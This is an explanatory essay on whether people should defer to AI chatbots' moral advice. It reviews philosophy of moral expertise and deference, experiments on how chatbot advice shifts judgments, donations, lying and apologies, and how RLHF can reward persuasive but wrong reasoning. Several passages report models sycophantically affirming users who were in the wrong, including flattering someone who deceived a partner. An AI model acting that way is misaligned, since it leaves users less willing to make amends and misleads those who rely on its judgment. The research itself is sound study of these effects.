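Schuster and Kilov compare the problem to face recognition. A system trained on clear, correctly labelled photographs of Barack Obama can learn to recognise him in blurry ones, even where people disagree about who is in the picture. But the system may fail to recognise Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, even in a clear photograph if the people who labelled the training photographs didn't know what he looks like. Researchers can detect this failure by testing the system on photographs of people they can identify.

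Most raters may likewise get a moral question wrong. Schuster and Kilov imagine a society that undervalues old people and so believes that a self-driving car should endanger them to protect the young. They assume only that someone could reasonably think this belief is mistaken. That person would have no good reason to accept the verdicts of a model trained on the majority's judgments, and couldn't settle the matter by checking a photograph.

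### Whether there are moral experts

Developers could instead ask people whose moral judgment is better than the average rater's, if such people exist. Peter Singer's *Moral experts* (1972) argues that someone who is familiar with moral concepts and arguments, and has plenty of time to gather information and think, should reach a sound conclusion more often than someone who is unfamiliar with them and in a hurry. Marcus gives a similar reason for trusting Appiah over crowd workers.

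Disagreement among moral philosophers is a weaker objection to their expertise than it looks, though it is a common one. They disagree about particular cases, general principles and even what morality is. But two advisers who are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and whose mistakes are independent, will disagree 42% of the time. Frequent disagreement does show that the advisers can't both be right nearly all the time, but Singer claimed only that experts would be right more often than other people.

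Experiments on philosophers' judgments are a bigger problem for Singer's view. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave philosophers and two comparison groups hypothetical moral cases in different orders. The cases raised questions such as whether causing harm is worse than allowing it, and whether people deserve more blame when their carelessness happens to end badly. The order should make no difference, but it changed the philosophers' verdicts about as much as the other groups'. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

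In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015), the same researchers also tested the effect of wording, using a trolley problem and a disease scenario in which the same policy can be described by how many people it would save or by how many would die. Philosophers were no less affected by wording or order than academics from other fields. Making them wait and encouraging them to think about different versions of the case did not reduce these effects. Neither did familiarity with the trolley problem or self-reported expertise on the issues. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021) reports that later studies have confirmed the findings on order.

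These results are evidence against the idea that training makes a philosopher's immediate verdicts more trustworthy. They are weaker evidence against Singer, who had in mind someone with time to gather facts and build an argument about a real problem. The 2015 experiment also compared philosophers with other academics, who may reason more carefully than the general public. Still, the experiment weakens the claim that a pause for reflection is enough.

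An ethicist's private conduct matters less here, unless self-interest has shaped the advice.

Singer's argument applies only partly to language models. In a person, wide reading and time to think are evidence of good judgment because they usually improve it. We can't assume the same of a model, whose verdict can change when someone rewords the case. Rewording can sway philosophers too, so this weakness alone doesn't show that either has better judgment.

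### How a novice can choose between experts

Even if some advisers are moral experts, laypeople still have to identify them. Goldman asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, without becoming an expert first. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments of their expertise (including formal qualifications), their interests and biases, and their track records.

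*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* gives the novice two options, to assess the issue directly or to assess how reliable the experts are. Goldman and later philosophers studied the second because novices who could settle the issue themselves wouldn't need experts. A blind comparison leaves raters only the first. They don't know who wrote the advice, so they can't consider the author's qualifications, interests or past record and have to rely on the text.

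#### Arguments

Laypeople are better able to judge advice from its text in ethics than in medicine. A patient reading about a new cancer drug may not understand the evidence, but nearly anyone can understand the claim that a friend would want to know about a partner's affair. Laypeople can therefore assess many of the reasons in moral advice directly. They are more likely to have trouble noticing what is missing or judging how much each reason should count.

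Goldman also argues that novices can use arguments indirectly. If one expert answers every objection from the other, who has no answer in return, a novice can reasonably infer that the first knows more, even without being able to judge who is right. Raters in the blind comparisons could not use this evidence, because Appiah and GPT-4o never responded to each other. Goldman considers a quick, smooth delivery a much weaker sign of expertise, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can have it without superior knowledge. A language model can produce fluent text even more easily, and on any subject.

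#### Other opinions and interests

Agreement from other experts helps only if they are at least partly independent. Someone who gets the same answer to a moral question from three chatbots has learned less than someone who gets the same answer from three people with different backgrounds. Developers train their models on overlapping text and by similar methods, so the models may share a mistake.

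An expert's interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites an analysis of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A chatbot has no career to protect, but its developer has a commercial interest in users coming back, and a columnist also wants readers to return. In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero asks what people should do when every available expert may be biased or have interests that differ from theirs. Someone choosing between a chatbot and a columnist is in roughly that position.

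#### Track records

Goldman thinks past success may be a novice's best evidence of expertise. In 2000, ordinary people could not work out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and check. A novice who sees someone make many such predictions correctly can infer that the person has special knowledge, even without understanding their methods. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about engines can see that a mechanic's repair worked.

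People can rarely check moral advice in a comparable way, because the outcome doesn't settle whether the advice was right. The woman can check factual predictions, such as whether her friend would be angry, and an adviser who keeps getting those right has shown useful knowledge. But two advisers could predict the friend's reaction equally well and still disagree about whether the woman owes her friend the truth.

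Models are easier to test than people because researchers can give a model thousands of cases and look for inconsistency or advice that nearly everyone rejects. But a new version may answer differently, as o1-mini did on the trolley problem, so one model's track record doesn't automatically apply to its successor.

### The credentials problem

Without a track record, it is hard to say what would qualify someone as a moral expert. Only a person who already knew the right answers could tell who was giving correct advice, and that person would have little need for an expert. This is the credentials problem, which the philosopher Michael Cholbi set out in 2007. It can arise even if moral experts exist.

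Schuster and Kilov compare ethics with dermatology. If two dermatologists disagree about whether a mole is cancerous, a biopsy can settle it. They may also use the profession's agreed standards to decide on treatment. Moral advisers have no comparable test, and they often disagree about the standards themselves.

To train an early system called MedEthEx, a medical ethicist went through cases such as a patient refusing treatment, scored how strongly each of four duties applied to the possible responses, and said which response was right. The system then looked for a rule that fit these verdicts and could be applied to new cases. It could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so whoever picked the ethicist also, in effect, picked the system's moral views. Replacing lay raters with experts when training a model has the same drawback unless someone can justify the choice of experts.

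The problem may be less severe for everyday advice. Hills (2013) points out in *Moral Testimony* that people need someone with relevant experience and good judgment who is right about the question at hand, not someone who is always right about morality. Such a person may not be hard to find. The woman might know somebody who has been in her position, handled it well and has no stake in the outcome. These criteria are harder to apply to a chatbot, which has no experience of its own and may describe other people's experiences just as well whether or not its judgment is good.

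David Enoch, a philosopher who defends moral deference, gives an example of a moral track record that can be assessed without an independent list of right answers. When a war breaks out, Enoch is inclined to think their own country is in the right, and sees the war more critically only weeks later. Enoch's colleague Alon criticises each war from the start, and Enoch always ends up agreeing. When the next war begins, Enoch has good reason to trust Alon's judgment over their own.

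The standard in this example is Enoch's own later judgment, so it can't reveal a mistake that Enoch never corrects. It also works only if Enoch reaches that later judgment independently. If a chatbot persuades the woman today and she still agrees with it next month, that may only show how persuasive it was. A chatbot that affirms what she already thinks would do even better by this standard.

### When to defer

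Even if the woman found an adviser with better moral judgment than her own, many philosophers would hesitate to say that she should simply follow its advice. Hills illustrates the puzzle with eating meat. Someone can reasonably ask a friend whether animals can suffer and believe the answer, but it seems odd to ask whether eating them is wrong and adopt the friend's view without knowing the reasons. Yet if the friend is right, deferring could give someone moral knowledge they lack.

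#### Moral understanding

Hills's explanation is that morality requires understanding as well as true beliefs. To understand why she should tell her friend, the woman must grasp the actual reason, which might be that the friend is about to buy a house with the partner on the basis of a lie. Hills breaks this grasp into six abilities:

- following someone else's explanation of why she should tell
- explaining it in her own words
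- concluding from the reason that she should tell
- drawing the right conclusion in a similar case, for example if the friend's business partner were hiding debts
- giving the right reason when told that she should tell
- giving the right reason in the similar case

Someone who has been told only "you should tell her" may know that this is true and still have none of these abilities. Hills also thinks that an action deserves moral credit only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. On her view, a shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him to does the right thing, but his action deserves no moral credit.

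In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Robert Howell objects less to deferring itself than to what it may reveal about a person's character or do to it. In a good person, beliefs, feelings and motives fit together, but someone who accepts on another's word that they should help the needy may feel no motivation to do it. Howell allows that deferring could almost always be the right choice when the alternative is a serious risk of acting wrongly, though it would have been better to reach the same view without deferring. Hills replies that accepting a true view on trust might be a first step towards making it one's own.

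These arguments apply to a model much as they do to a person, because they concern what the person receiving the advice understands. Chatbots usually give reasons, which should help that person understand. *Moral testimony* (Hills, 2019) distinguishes passing on knowledge second-hand from teaching that gives the learner first-hand knowledge, and a good explanation from a chatbot could teach in this way. However, participants in *Justification optional* accepted moral advice no more readily when it came with reasons, so some people may defer even when they are given an explanation.

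On Hills's account, a person can understand why something is right only if it is right and they have learned the real reason. Someone who can repeat a persuasive but wrong argument in their own words may feel that they understand, and could be harder to correct than someone who knows they are taking advice on trust.

#### The case for deferring

Enoch's *Moral Deference* (2014) argues that, other things being equal, people have a duty to minimise their risk of acting wrongly. If the woman has a 40% chance of choosing wrongly on her own but a 20% chance if she follows an adviser, insisting on working it out herself would put her interest in moral understanding ahead of the friend's interest in being treated rightly. Enoch concludes that deferring is sometimes required and can even be admirable.

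Hills accepts some exceptions too. Children may defer, and so may adults who have reason to distrust their own judgment. In an example from the philosopher Karen Jones, Peter sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognising any but blatant cases. When the women he knows tell him that a man's behaviour is sexist, he should believe them even if he can't see why. An adult who knows that anger clouds their judgment about an ex-partner might have a similar reason to listen to someone calmer.

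The dispute is therefore largely about how often deference is justified and what is lost by deferring. Hills can agree that Peter should defer while thinking it would be better if he could see the sexism himself. Enoch can agree that something seems wrong with deference, and he explains this by the emotions that go with moral judgment. A decent person feels bad about having hurt a friend, whereas someone who has only deferred may feel bad about having done whatever the adviser called wrong.

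The philosopher Paulina Sliwa thinks there may be nothing wrong with moral deference itself. As Hills reports, Sliwa argues that the familiar examples seem odd for other reasons. Some trouble us because the person doesn't know that killing innocent people is wrong. Others concern disputed questions such as eating meat, where a reliable adviser would be hard to find on any view. Some people also ask for moral advice mainly to avoid responsibility.

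Sarah McGrath uses the oddness of moral deference to raise a puzzle for moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. If such facts exist, deferring to someone who knows them should seem as natural as deferring to a geographer about a capital city. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers an explanation consistent with moral realism. On this account, people are suspicious of moral deference for the same reason they would be suspicious of deferring to an equal, someone no better placed to know the answer.

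On that view, whether to defer to a model depends on whether it is better placed than the user, so the question is again about its credentials. In Enoch's argument, too, the woman gains from following an adviser with a 20% risk of error only if she has reason to believe her own risk is higher. Blind ratings don't give her that reason, and neither does her own impression that the chatbot is wise, which is just another rating. The result from the small expert panel in the Wharton study is also too uncertain to give her one.

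The woman can take the model's advice into account without obeying it. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that a system's output should count as one reason among others and shouldn't replace a person's own judgment. The paper is about systems that outperform human experts, and for tasks like classifying images, researchers can measure how much better the system is. Nobody has a comparable figure for moral advice, so it is hard to say how much weight she should give it. She can still use it to find considerations she had missed, and judge those for herself.

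### Legitimacy as a reason for oversight

Human oversight may have value apart from improving the advice, because people may be entitled to a say in decisions that affect them even if they would sometimes decide badly. Schuster and Kilov distinguish two reasons for accepting a decision one disagrees with. One is that the person who made it probably knows better, as with an airline pilot. The other is that the decision came from a fair procedure, as with an election, where voters on the losing side can accept the result without thinking the majority was right.

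So a model with better moral judgment than any human might still need oversight. Suppose a hospital used one to decide whether patients with a history of drug abuse should wait longer for donor organs. Even if the model scored well on moral reasoning, patients could reasonably object that nobody they elected had approved the policy and that they had no way to challenge it.

Schuster and Kilov argue that preference ratings don't answer it either. In a referendum on donor organs, people could debate a stated policy and then vote on it. Raters who compare a model's answers don't discuss them with one another, don't know what general policy the model will learn, and can't trace how their choices affected it. Training that combines everyone's ratings in a single reward model also tends to treat disagreement as noise, so the majority's view prevails. Hiring a representative group of raters would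 make the sample fairer, but they still wouldn't be debating a policy and voting on it.

Letting the public write the principles comes closer to a democratic procedure. In 2023, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and they cast 38,252 votes. They agreed on most statements but split into two groups on others, including whether AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities. Schuster and Kilov accept that voting could make the principles legitimate, but object that training then turns them into behaviour that the voters could neither foresee nor fully understand.

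That objection may demand too much, because voters can't foresee how judges will apply a new law either. Schuster and Kilov partly allow for this. They think people can have good reason to accept decisions by unelected officials if elected bodies oversee those officials indirectly and the officials give reasonable justifications that people can contest. They suggest holding AI systems to the same standard and also requiring that the stated reasons be the ones that produced the decision.

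Their argument is about decisions with wide effects on society, such as criminal sentences and the allocation of kidneys, and it has less force where people are free to ignore the advice. A chatbot doesn't need a democratic mandate to suggest how to break bad news. But a single model may give millions of people similar advice about loyalty and honesty, so the public has some interest in how its developer chose the views behind that advice.

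The woman has a more personal claim to decide, even if the model is right more often than she is, because she has to face her friend afterwards. The friend will want to hear her reasons, and "the chatbot told me to" would be a poor answer even if the advice was good.

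## What people do after a model gives them moral advice

A woman who asks a chatbot whether to tell her friend about an affair might think the advice is excellent and still ignore it. She might be convinced that she should tell her friend but not do it. Or she might tell her friend, as she had already planned to before asking. After years of asking a chatbot such questions, she might also find it harder to answer them on her own.

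Rating advice highly, changing one's stated judgment, changing one's behaviour, and losing the habit of judging for oneself are separate outcomes. The blind comparisons measured only ratings, which are a poor guide to the other three. In the lottery experiment, people rated a chatbot far above a human adviser but gave about as much to charity as people who received no advice.

### Stated judgments

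Two weeks after ChatGPT's release in 2022, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it several times, in slightly different words, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Sometimes it argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. In their study, *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), they showed each participant one of six answers, three for and three against. The participant then judged whether it is right either to pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley or to push a man off a bridge to stop it. Some read that the advice came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from a moral adviser.

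People were more likely to approve of sacrificing one person to save five after reading an argument for it than after reading one against it. When the sacrifice meant pushing someone off a bridge, the advice reversed the majority's verdict. The advice had almost the same effect whether or not people were told it came from ChatGPT.

Most participants didn't think the advice had affected them, and 80% said they would have made the same judgment without it. The advice may have made no difference to many of them. But it was assigned at random, so if participants could discount its influence, their answers about what they would have decided without it should have been similar whichever side they had read. Instead, those who had read an argument for the sacrifice were more likely to think they would have approved of it anyway. Participants also considered other people easier to sway, and 79% rated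 themselves more ethical than the other participants.

Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could correctly say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. They had announced this rule in advance, and leaving out people who never took in the advice is reasonable. But people who agree with advice may also remember it better, which would make the advice look more influential than it was. And because everyone received advice, the experiment can't show whether the arguments for the sacrifice moved people more than the arguments against it.

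Ikeda's follow-up, *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (2024), covers two studies with 1,925 people in total. ChatGPT's advice again had about as much influence as an expert's, but it did not affect some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions. Both kinds of advice had more effect on people who generally fear being wrong, and this was unrelated to how much they trusted AI.

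When a chatbot gives different people opposite advice, its effects on public opinion partly cancel out. The effects of a model like o1-mini would not, because it gave nearly everyone the same advice, to pull the lever. Pfeffer and colleagues add that people come to trust the ChatGPT brand rather than a particular version, so they may follow a new model's moral advice without noticing that it differs from the old one's.

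#### A machine compared with a crowd

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch found that people often go along with a group's plainly wrong answer. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) adapted his method to moral dilemmas, with 165 participants in Russia. Some joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same scripted answers. Others heard a synthetic voice they believed was an AI, which gave its answers either alone or with a sentence or two of ethical reasoning. On 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the scripted answer went against what most people consider right. A control group answered alone.

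The AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the six actors did, and the AI that gave only answers influenced them less. Participants answered aloud and then wrote an answer privately. In the group with the actors, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% for the AI with reasons and 0.8% for the AI without. One participant who had heard the answers without reasons explained why a machine exerts less social pressure: "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

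Venerina and colleagues conclude that the crowd changed what people were willing to say, while the AI's reasons changed what they thought. They suggest the change in thinking may last longer, but they didn't contact anyone later. People may also have written what they had just said aloud to be consistent, rather than because they had changed their minds. The main measure is also hard to interpret. They describe it as the distance from the control group's answers and count a small distance as conformity, although they had written the script to contradict the control group. Their ranking makes sense only if they measured the distance from the scripted answers instead.

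Reasons mattered in this experiment, but participants in *Justification optional* accepted moral advice just as readily without them. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites work by Landes and colleagues in which people rarely adopted advice that came with bad reasons. These findings are compatible if people will accept advice without reasons but notice when the reasons given are bad. Reasons probably also matter more when a robotic voice keeps giving answers most listeners find wrong than when an adviser recommends something sensible.

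#### A model in a group discussion

In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2025), 217 students discussed in groups of three whether a self-driving car should protect its passenger, protect pedestrians or choose at random. In about two-thirds of the groups, the third member was GPT-5 posing as a student. It either encouraged agreement or questioned what the others wrote. Only about a quarter of the students recognised it as an AI.

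Students who talked with the supportive model gave a reason or a qualification for 86% of their claims, compared with 76% in groups without a model. The contrarian model did not reliably change this percentage. Whether students changed their choice after the ten-minute discussion depended mainly on their initial choice, and hardly at all on whether a model had taken part.

The measure of reasoning covers only whether a claim came with a reason, not whether the reason was good. The result for final choices is also less reassuring than it looks, because Jin and colleagues set the model's manner but didn't give it a verdict to argue for. A persuasive model arguing that every car should protect its passenger might have changed more minds.

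### Decisions about money

Maier and colleagues measured ratings and behaviour in the same experiment, using a decision that, unlike a trolley problem, could cost participants money. Roughly 150 of the 572 participants served as the human advisers. The rest each decided how to split the £97 lottery prize between themselves and the malaria charity, knowing that the researchers would carry out the winner's decision.

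| | Talked to ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | Talked to a person | Decided alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |
| Advisers who affirmed the person's plan | 87% | 47% | |
| Advisers who suggested an amount | 64% | 33% | |
| Average words written by the adviser | 525 | 65 | |

People rated ChatGPT 0.92 standard deviations more trustworthy than the human advisers. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 82% of the people who talked to ChatGPT rated it above the human advisers' average. ChatGPT also shared more facts about the charity and explained its recommendations more often. Yet the differences in donations were not statistically significant.

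ChatGPT may still have had an effect. People who talked to it gave £4.60 less on average than people who decided alone, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about £10 to a rise of about £1. So it's unlikely that ChatGPT made people much more generous, but it could have led them to give quite a lot less. The evidence that ChatGPT and the human advisers had the same effect is somewhat stronger, since the data are about five times as likely if their effects were the same as if they differed.

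People with an adviser first stated how much they meant to give. That amount accounted for roughly two-thirds of the variation in what they finally gave, so large changes of mind must have been uncommon. Stating a figure may have made people less open to advice, and those who decided alone didn't have to state one. When advisers suggested an amount, it averaged about £36, which was more than the average donation in any of the three groups, so their suggestions evidently didn't change what people gave very much.

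Only 64% of the people with a human adviser believed that they were talking to a human, even though the researchers had promised not to deceive anyone. This could have hidden a difference between the groups, but Maier and colleagues still found no difference in donations when they looked only at people who believed what they had been told. The result may not apply to other decisions about money. Maier and colleagues cite earlier work by Babin and Chauhan, in which human advice led to more generous behaviour in economic games than AI advice did.

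#### Advice to lie

In an earlier experiment, a much weaker model clearly changed what people did. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023), later published in the Economic Journal, tested advice about lying. Participants rolled a die in private and reported the number, knowing that one in ten would receive 50p for each point. Nobody could tell whether an individual had lied, but honest reports should average 3.5.

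First, 367 other people wrote advice that encouraged either honesty or lying. The researchers trained GPT-J, a small open model, on these texts and had it write more advice. They picked clear, coherent examples from both the people and the model, then gave each of the 1,817 participants either one piece of advice or none.

| Advice (source not disclosed) | Average report |
|---|---|
| None | 3.98 |
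| Encouraged honesty, by GPT-J | 4.00 |
| Encouraged honesty, by a person | 3.92 |
| Encouraged lying, by GPT-J | 4.59 |
| Encouraged lying, by a person | 4.58 |

Advice to lie raised the average claim by about 0.6 points, or 30p, whether a person or the model had written it. When the researchers told people that an AI had written the advice, the average claim was 4.61, so disclosure did not reduce the advice's effect.

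Leib and colleagues' experiment could have missed a useful effect of advice to be honest, although they conclude that such advice doesn't work. People without advice averaged only 0.48 points above the honest average, so there was little lying to reduce. The margin of error allows for GPT-J's advice to be honest having lowered reports by up to about 0.28 points, more than half of that gap.

Advice to lie probably worked partly because it gave people an excuse for something they were tempted to do. Participants who read it thought exaggerating was more justifiable (41 out of 100, compared with 28 after advice to be honest). They still accepted most of the responsibility for their reports and shared about as much of it with an AI adviser as with a human one.

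### Decisions in people's own lives

The largest study of whether people act on a chatbot's advice suggests that most do. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter reported following the advice.

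Among people who discussed personal issues with the model, 75.6% reported following its advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had only chatted about their hobbies. The 16-point difference is a better guide than the 75.6% to how readily people act on personal advice, since some people will report following almost any suggestion. Nobody checked whether participants had done what they reported. They may also have been advised to do things they were going to do anyway, such as phoning a sister or applying for a job.

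People followed advice no less often when more was at stake, and 62% of those who rated their problem as very severe reported following it. Luettgau and colleagues see this as a sign that people don't adjust their reliance to the possible consequences. But advice about a serious problem may be cautious and easy to accept, such as to see a doctor, and following it could be reasonable. Very little of the advice was harmful by the researchers' standards, and they filtered out what was.

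Giving the model information about the user raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The model's overall sycophancy was unrelated to whether people followed the advice, although a later exploratory analysis linked flattery to higher rates of following it. After a few weeks, people who had received personal advice had no better well-being than those who had discussed hobbies.

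#### Sycophantic advice and apologies

Quarrels usually involve a moral question, while health and career advice often doesn't. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how a model's approval affects people's willingness to make up after a quarrel. In two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In a third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a model set up to take their side or challenge them.

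| Effect of approval compared with disapproval | Imagined conflicts | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 43% and 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 21% and 28% lower | 10% lower |

The effects were considerably smaller when people discussed their own lives, perhaps because they already had firm opinions and information the model lacked. Still, a single conversation made a difference. Cheng and colleagues found that 75% of participants who received disapproving responses apologised or admitted fault in their messages to the other person, compared with 50% of those who received approving ones.

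Approving replies were no more influential when they had a warm tone or were attributed to a human. Participants who believed an AI had written a reply trusted it less, but it affected their judgment just as much. Approval had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective, which is worrying because sycophantic answers can sound neutral. Stanford (2026) gives the example of someone who had pretended to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" but attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

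Participants also rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. They placed more trust in the model that gave these replies and were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. "Dependence" is a strong word for this, because Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions after one conversation and did not record whether they came back.

The experiments had no neutral reply for comparison, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. They therefore can't show how much of the difference came from approval making people stubborn and how much from disapproval making them sorry. No one knew who had been at fault in the real conflicts, either. Some participants were presumably in the right, so a model that encouraged them to apologise wasn't necessarily giving them better advice.

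#### The dispute about Reddit

Cheng and colleagues also tested how often 11 models side with the user. They selected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum, all by people the forum's readers had judged to be in the wrong. The models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases. The human rate is 0% because of how the researchers selected the posts.

Maier and colleagues object that people on Reddit are expected to be argumentative, so almost any adviser would look sycophantic by comparison. In a letter to Science, quoted by Simanaitis (2026) in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, Shaoshuai Meng made the related point that highly rated comments and expert answers may not represent ordinary conversation, in which people also flatter one another. A friend, for example, would probably be kinder than a stranger on a forum.

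In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues argue that the right comparison depends on the role people expect a chatbot to play. Many people treat it as a neutral outsider, so strangers with no stake in a quarrel are a suitable comparison. Cheng and colleagues had also found similar results using the judgments of paid online workers. They accept that people closer to the advice-seeker might judge differently, but leave open by how much.

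The lottery experiment partly supports both sides. Its human advisers chatted live with the person they advised, and nearly half affirmed the person's plan, so Reddit does make people look harsher than they are in conversation. But ChatGPT affirmed the plan almost twice as often, so it was much more sycophantic than people in the same position. The dispute has little bearing on the experiment with real conflicts, which compared two versions of a model with each other.

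### Why advice changes some decisions and not others

Luettgau and colleagues counted how many people followed a chatbot's personal advice and found that about three-quarters did. Maier and colleagues compared what people donated with and without a chatbot's advice and found that a chatbot they trusted made no clear difference. Both findings can be true because people can follow advice that matches what they already planned to do. For example, if someone plans to give £20, the chatbot replies that £20 is a generous amount, and they then give £20, they have followed the advice without changing their donation.

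Whether the model adapts to the user therefore explains much of the difference between these studies. Krügel and colleagues and Leib and colleagues gave people fixed texts, so the advice often contradicted what the reader would have chosen, and any influence could show up as a changed choice. In the lottery experiment, ChatGPT gave the whole prize to charity when the researchers asked it to decide, but in conversation it mostly endorsed the user's plan. If it had argued for donating £97 every time, it might have raised donations, or people might have liked it less.

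An adaptive model can still do harm without changing anyone's plan. In the experiments on conflicts, approval left people more certain they were right and less willing to make amends. The lottery experiment would not have detected this influence, because it compared how much people gave, not how open they remained to giving more. If the woman has already decided to keep quiet and the chatbot agrees, her behaviour won't change, but she may stop wondering whether she should have told her friend.

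The strength of the recommendation also matters, though it isn't enough by itself. Trolley arguments for a definite side shifted people's judgments, while discussions with a model that had no position to argue left students' final choices mostly unchanged. But the advice to be honest about the die was as clear as the advice to lie, and only the advice to lie had a detectable effect. A firm recommendation probably works best when it permits something the person already wants to do.

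Stakes are the least convincing explanation. Luettgau and colleagues found no sign within their study that people resist advice more when they have something to lose, and people lied more when advised to when real money depended on the die roll. The idea is plausible, and the contrast between trolleys and donations fits it, but the experiments differ in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of stakes.

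Researchers could test these explanations together by repeating the lottery experiment with two versions of the same chatbot, one that always argues for a large donation and one that supports whatever the user proposes. They could vary the size of the prize to test the effect of stakes. They could also ask participants how certain they are before and after the conversation, to detect any influence that doesn't show up in the donations.

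### Losing the habit of judging for oneself

All these experiments measured the effects of one conversation or one piece of advice. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), the philosopher Shannon Vallor considers what happens over years. When machines took over skilled trades, workers lost the chance to practise and eventually lost the skill. Vallor argues that people can lose moral skill in the same way if technology handles moral decisions for them, because they learn to notice what matters in a situation and respond well to it by dealing with real cases and learning from their mistakes.

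Vallor's examples include robots that care for sick and elderly people. A family that leaves all the care of a frail parent to a machine may be spared exhausting work, but may also have fewer chances to learn patience. Vallor did not think this outcome was inevitable, and argued that technology could also help people develop moral skills.

Asking a chatbot for moral advice reduces people's practice at moral reasoning only if it replaces thinking they would otherwise have done. Someone who would have worked out for herself what to say to a friend loses some practice when a chatbot tells her, but someone who would have asked her mother and done as she was told loses little. Zheng and colleagues found that people who often seek moral advice from chatbots also tend to seek it from friends and family, which suggests that many use chatbots in addition to their other advisers. But a survey taken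 at one time can't show whether chatbots are gradually replacing those advisers.

There is no direct evidence yet that using chatbots makes people worse at moral judgment. Myra Cheng told Stanford that AI makes it easy to avoid friction with other people and that people may get worse at handling uncomfortable situations, but she was describing a concern rather than a finding. People's intention to return to a chatbot that approves of them suggests demand for it, but doesn't show that they have lost any ability. The closest evidence may be the very long conversations described in *Who's in Charge?*, in which users adopted a chatbot's verdicts as their own standards. Those users might have judged poorly before they talked to a chatbot.

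There is just as little evidence of a benefit. Students who talked with a supportive model backed up more of their claims during the discussion, but the explanations they wrote on their own afterwards were hardly more complex. In the conformity experiment, one participant who heard the AI's reasons thought it would have been "more difficult for me to choose without it". This participant may have been learning from the AI or starting to rely on it.

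In a proper test, which would take months, researchers would assign some people to use a chatbot for their moral questions and others to manage without one, then give everyone new cases to judge unaided. Cases like the story of Ethan and the cat would work well because they test whether people notice possible neglect that nobody has pointed out. Ratings of the chatbot's advice could not replace this test, because people who had become worse at finding faults in advice would find fewer of them and might well rate the advice more highly than before.

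## How training on moral ratings can reward persuasive but wrong reasoning

If raters tend to overrate a certain kind of moral argument, training on their ratings can teach a model to produce more of it. The result can be persuasive but wrong moral reasoning, which wins agreement even though it omits, misweighs or misstates what matters in the case. This can happen without anyone intending it or any single rater making a serious mistake.

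It is easy to show mathematically how training on moral ratings could reward persuasive but wrong reasoning. The evidence that this does happen with moral questions is weaker, and the best-known experiment, which was about reading and programming, has held up badly.

### From choices to scores

Take the two answers about the affair again, with A in favour of telling the friend soon and B in favour of giving the partner a week to confess. Developers usually assume that the reward model's scores predict raters' choices like this:

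Probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

This is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. The probability is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A is one point ahead, and 88% if A is two points ahead. A score of 3 means nothing by itself, because only the difference matters.

Developers fit the reward model by comparing its predictions with raters' choices on many pairs of answers. After each pair, training raises the score of the chosen answer and lowers the other's. The size of this correction is proportional to the probability the model had given the rejected answer. That probability is 0.5 if the model had given the rater's choice a 50% chance, but only 0.12 if it had given that choice an 88% chance.

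Developers then train the language model to get high scores, with a penalty for becoming too different from the original model. Researchers call the whole process reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of RLHF in which training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(β × score), then rescales the results to add up to 1. A larger β makes training favour high-scoring answers more strongly. If one answer scores a point higher than another, its probability relative to the other's rises by a factor of about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 20 when β is 3.

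None of these formulas includes moral quality, which affects the result only as far as it affects what raters choose. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) accordingly describes the reward model as predicting the "perceived quality" of answers.

Some of the difference between perceived and real quality is noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that identical content in one set of ratings received scores across the whole scale, and suggests that people may have no real preference between many routine answers. This noise does limited damage because it partly cancels out over many raters, unlike a shared liking for soothing answers.

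### Picking the best-rated of 16 answers

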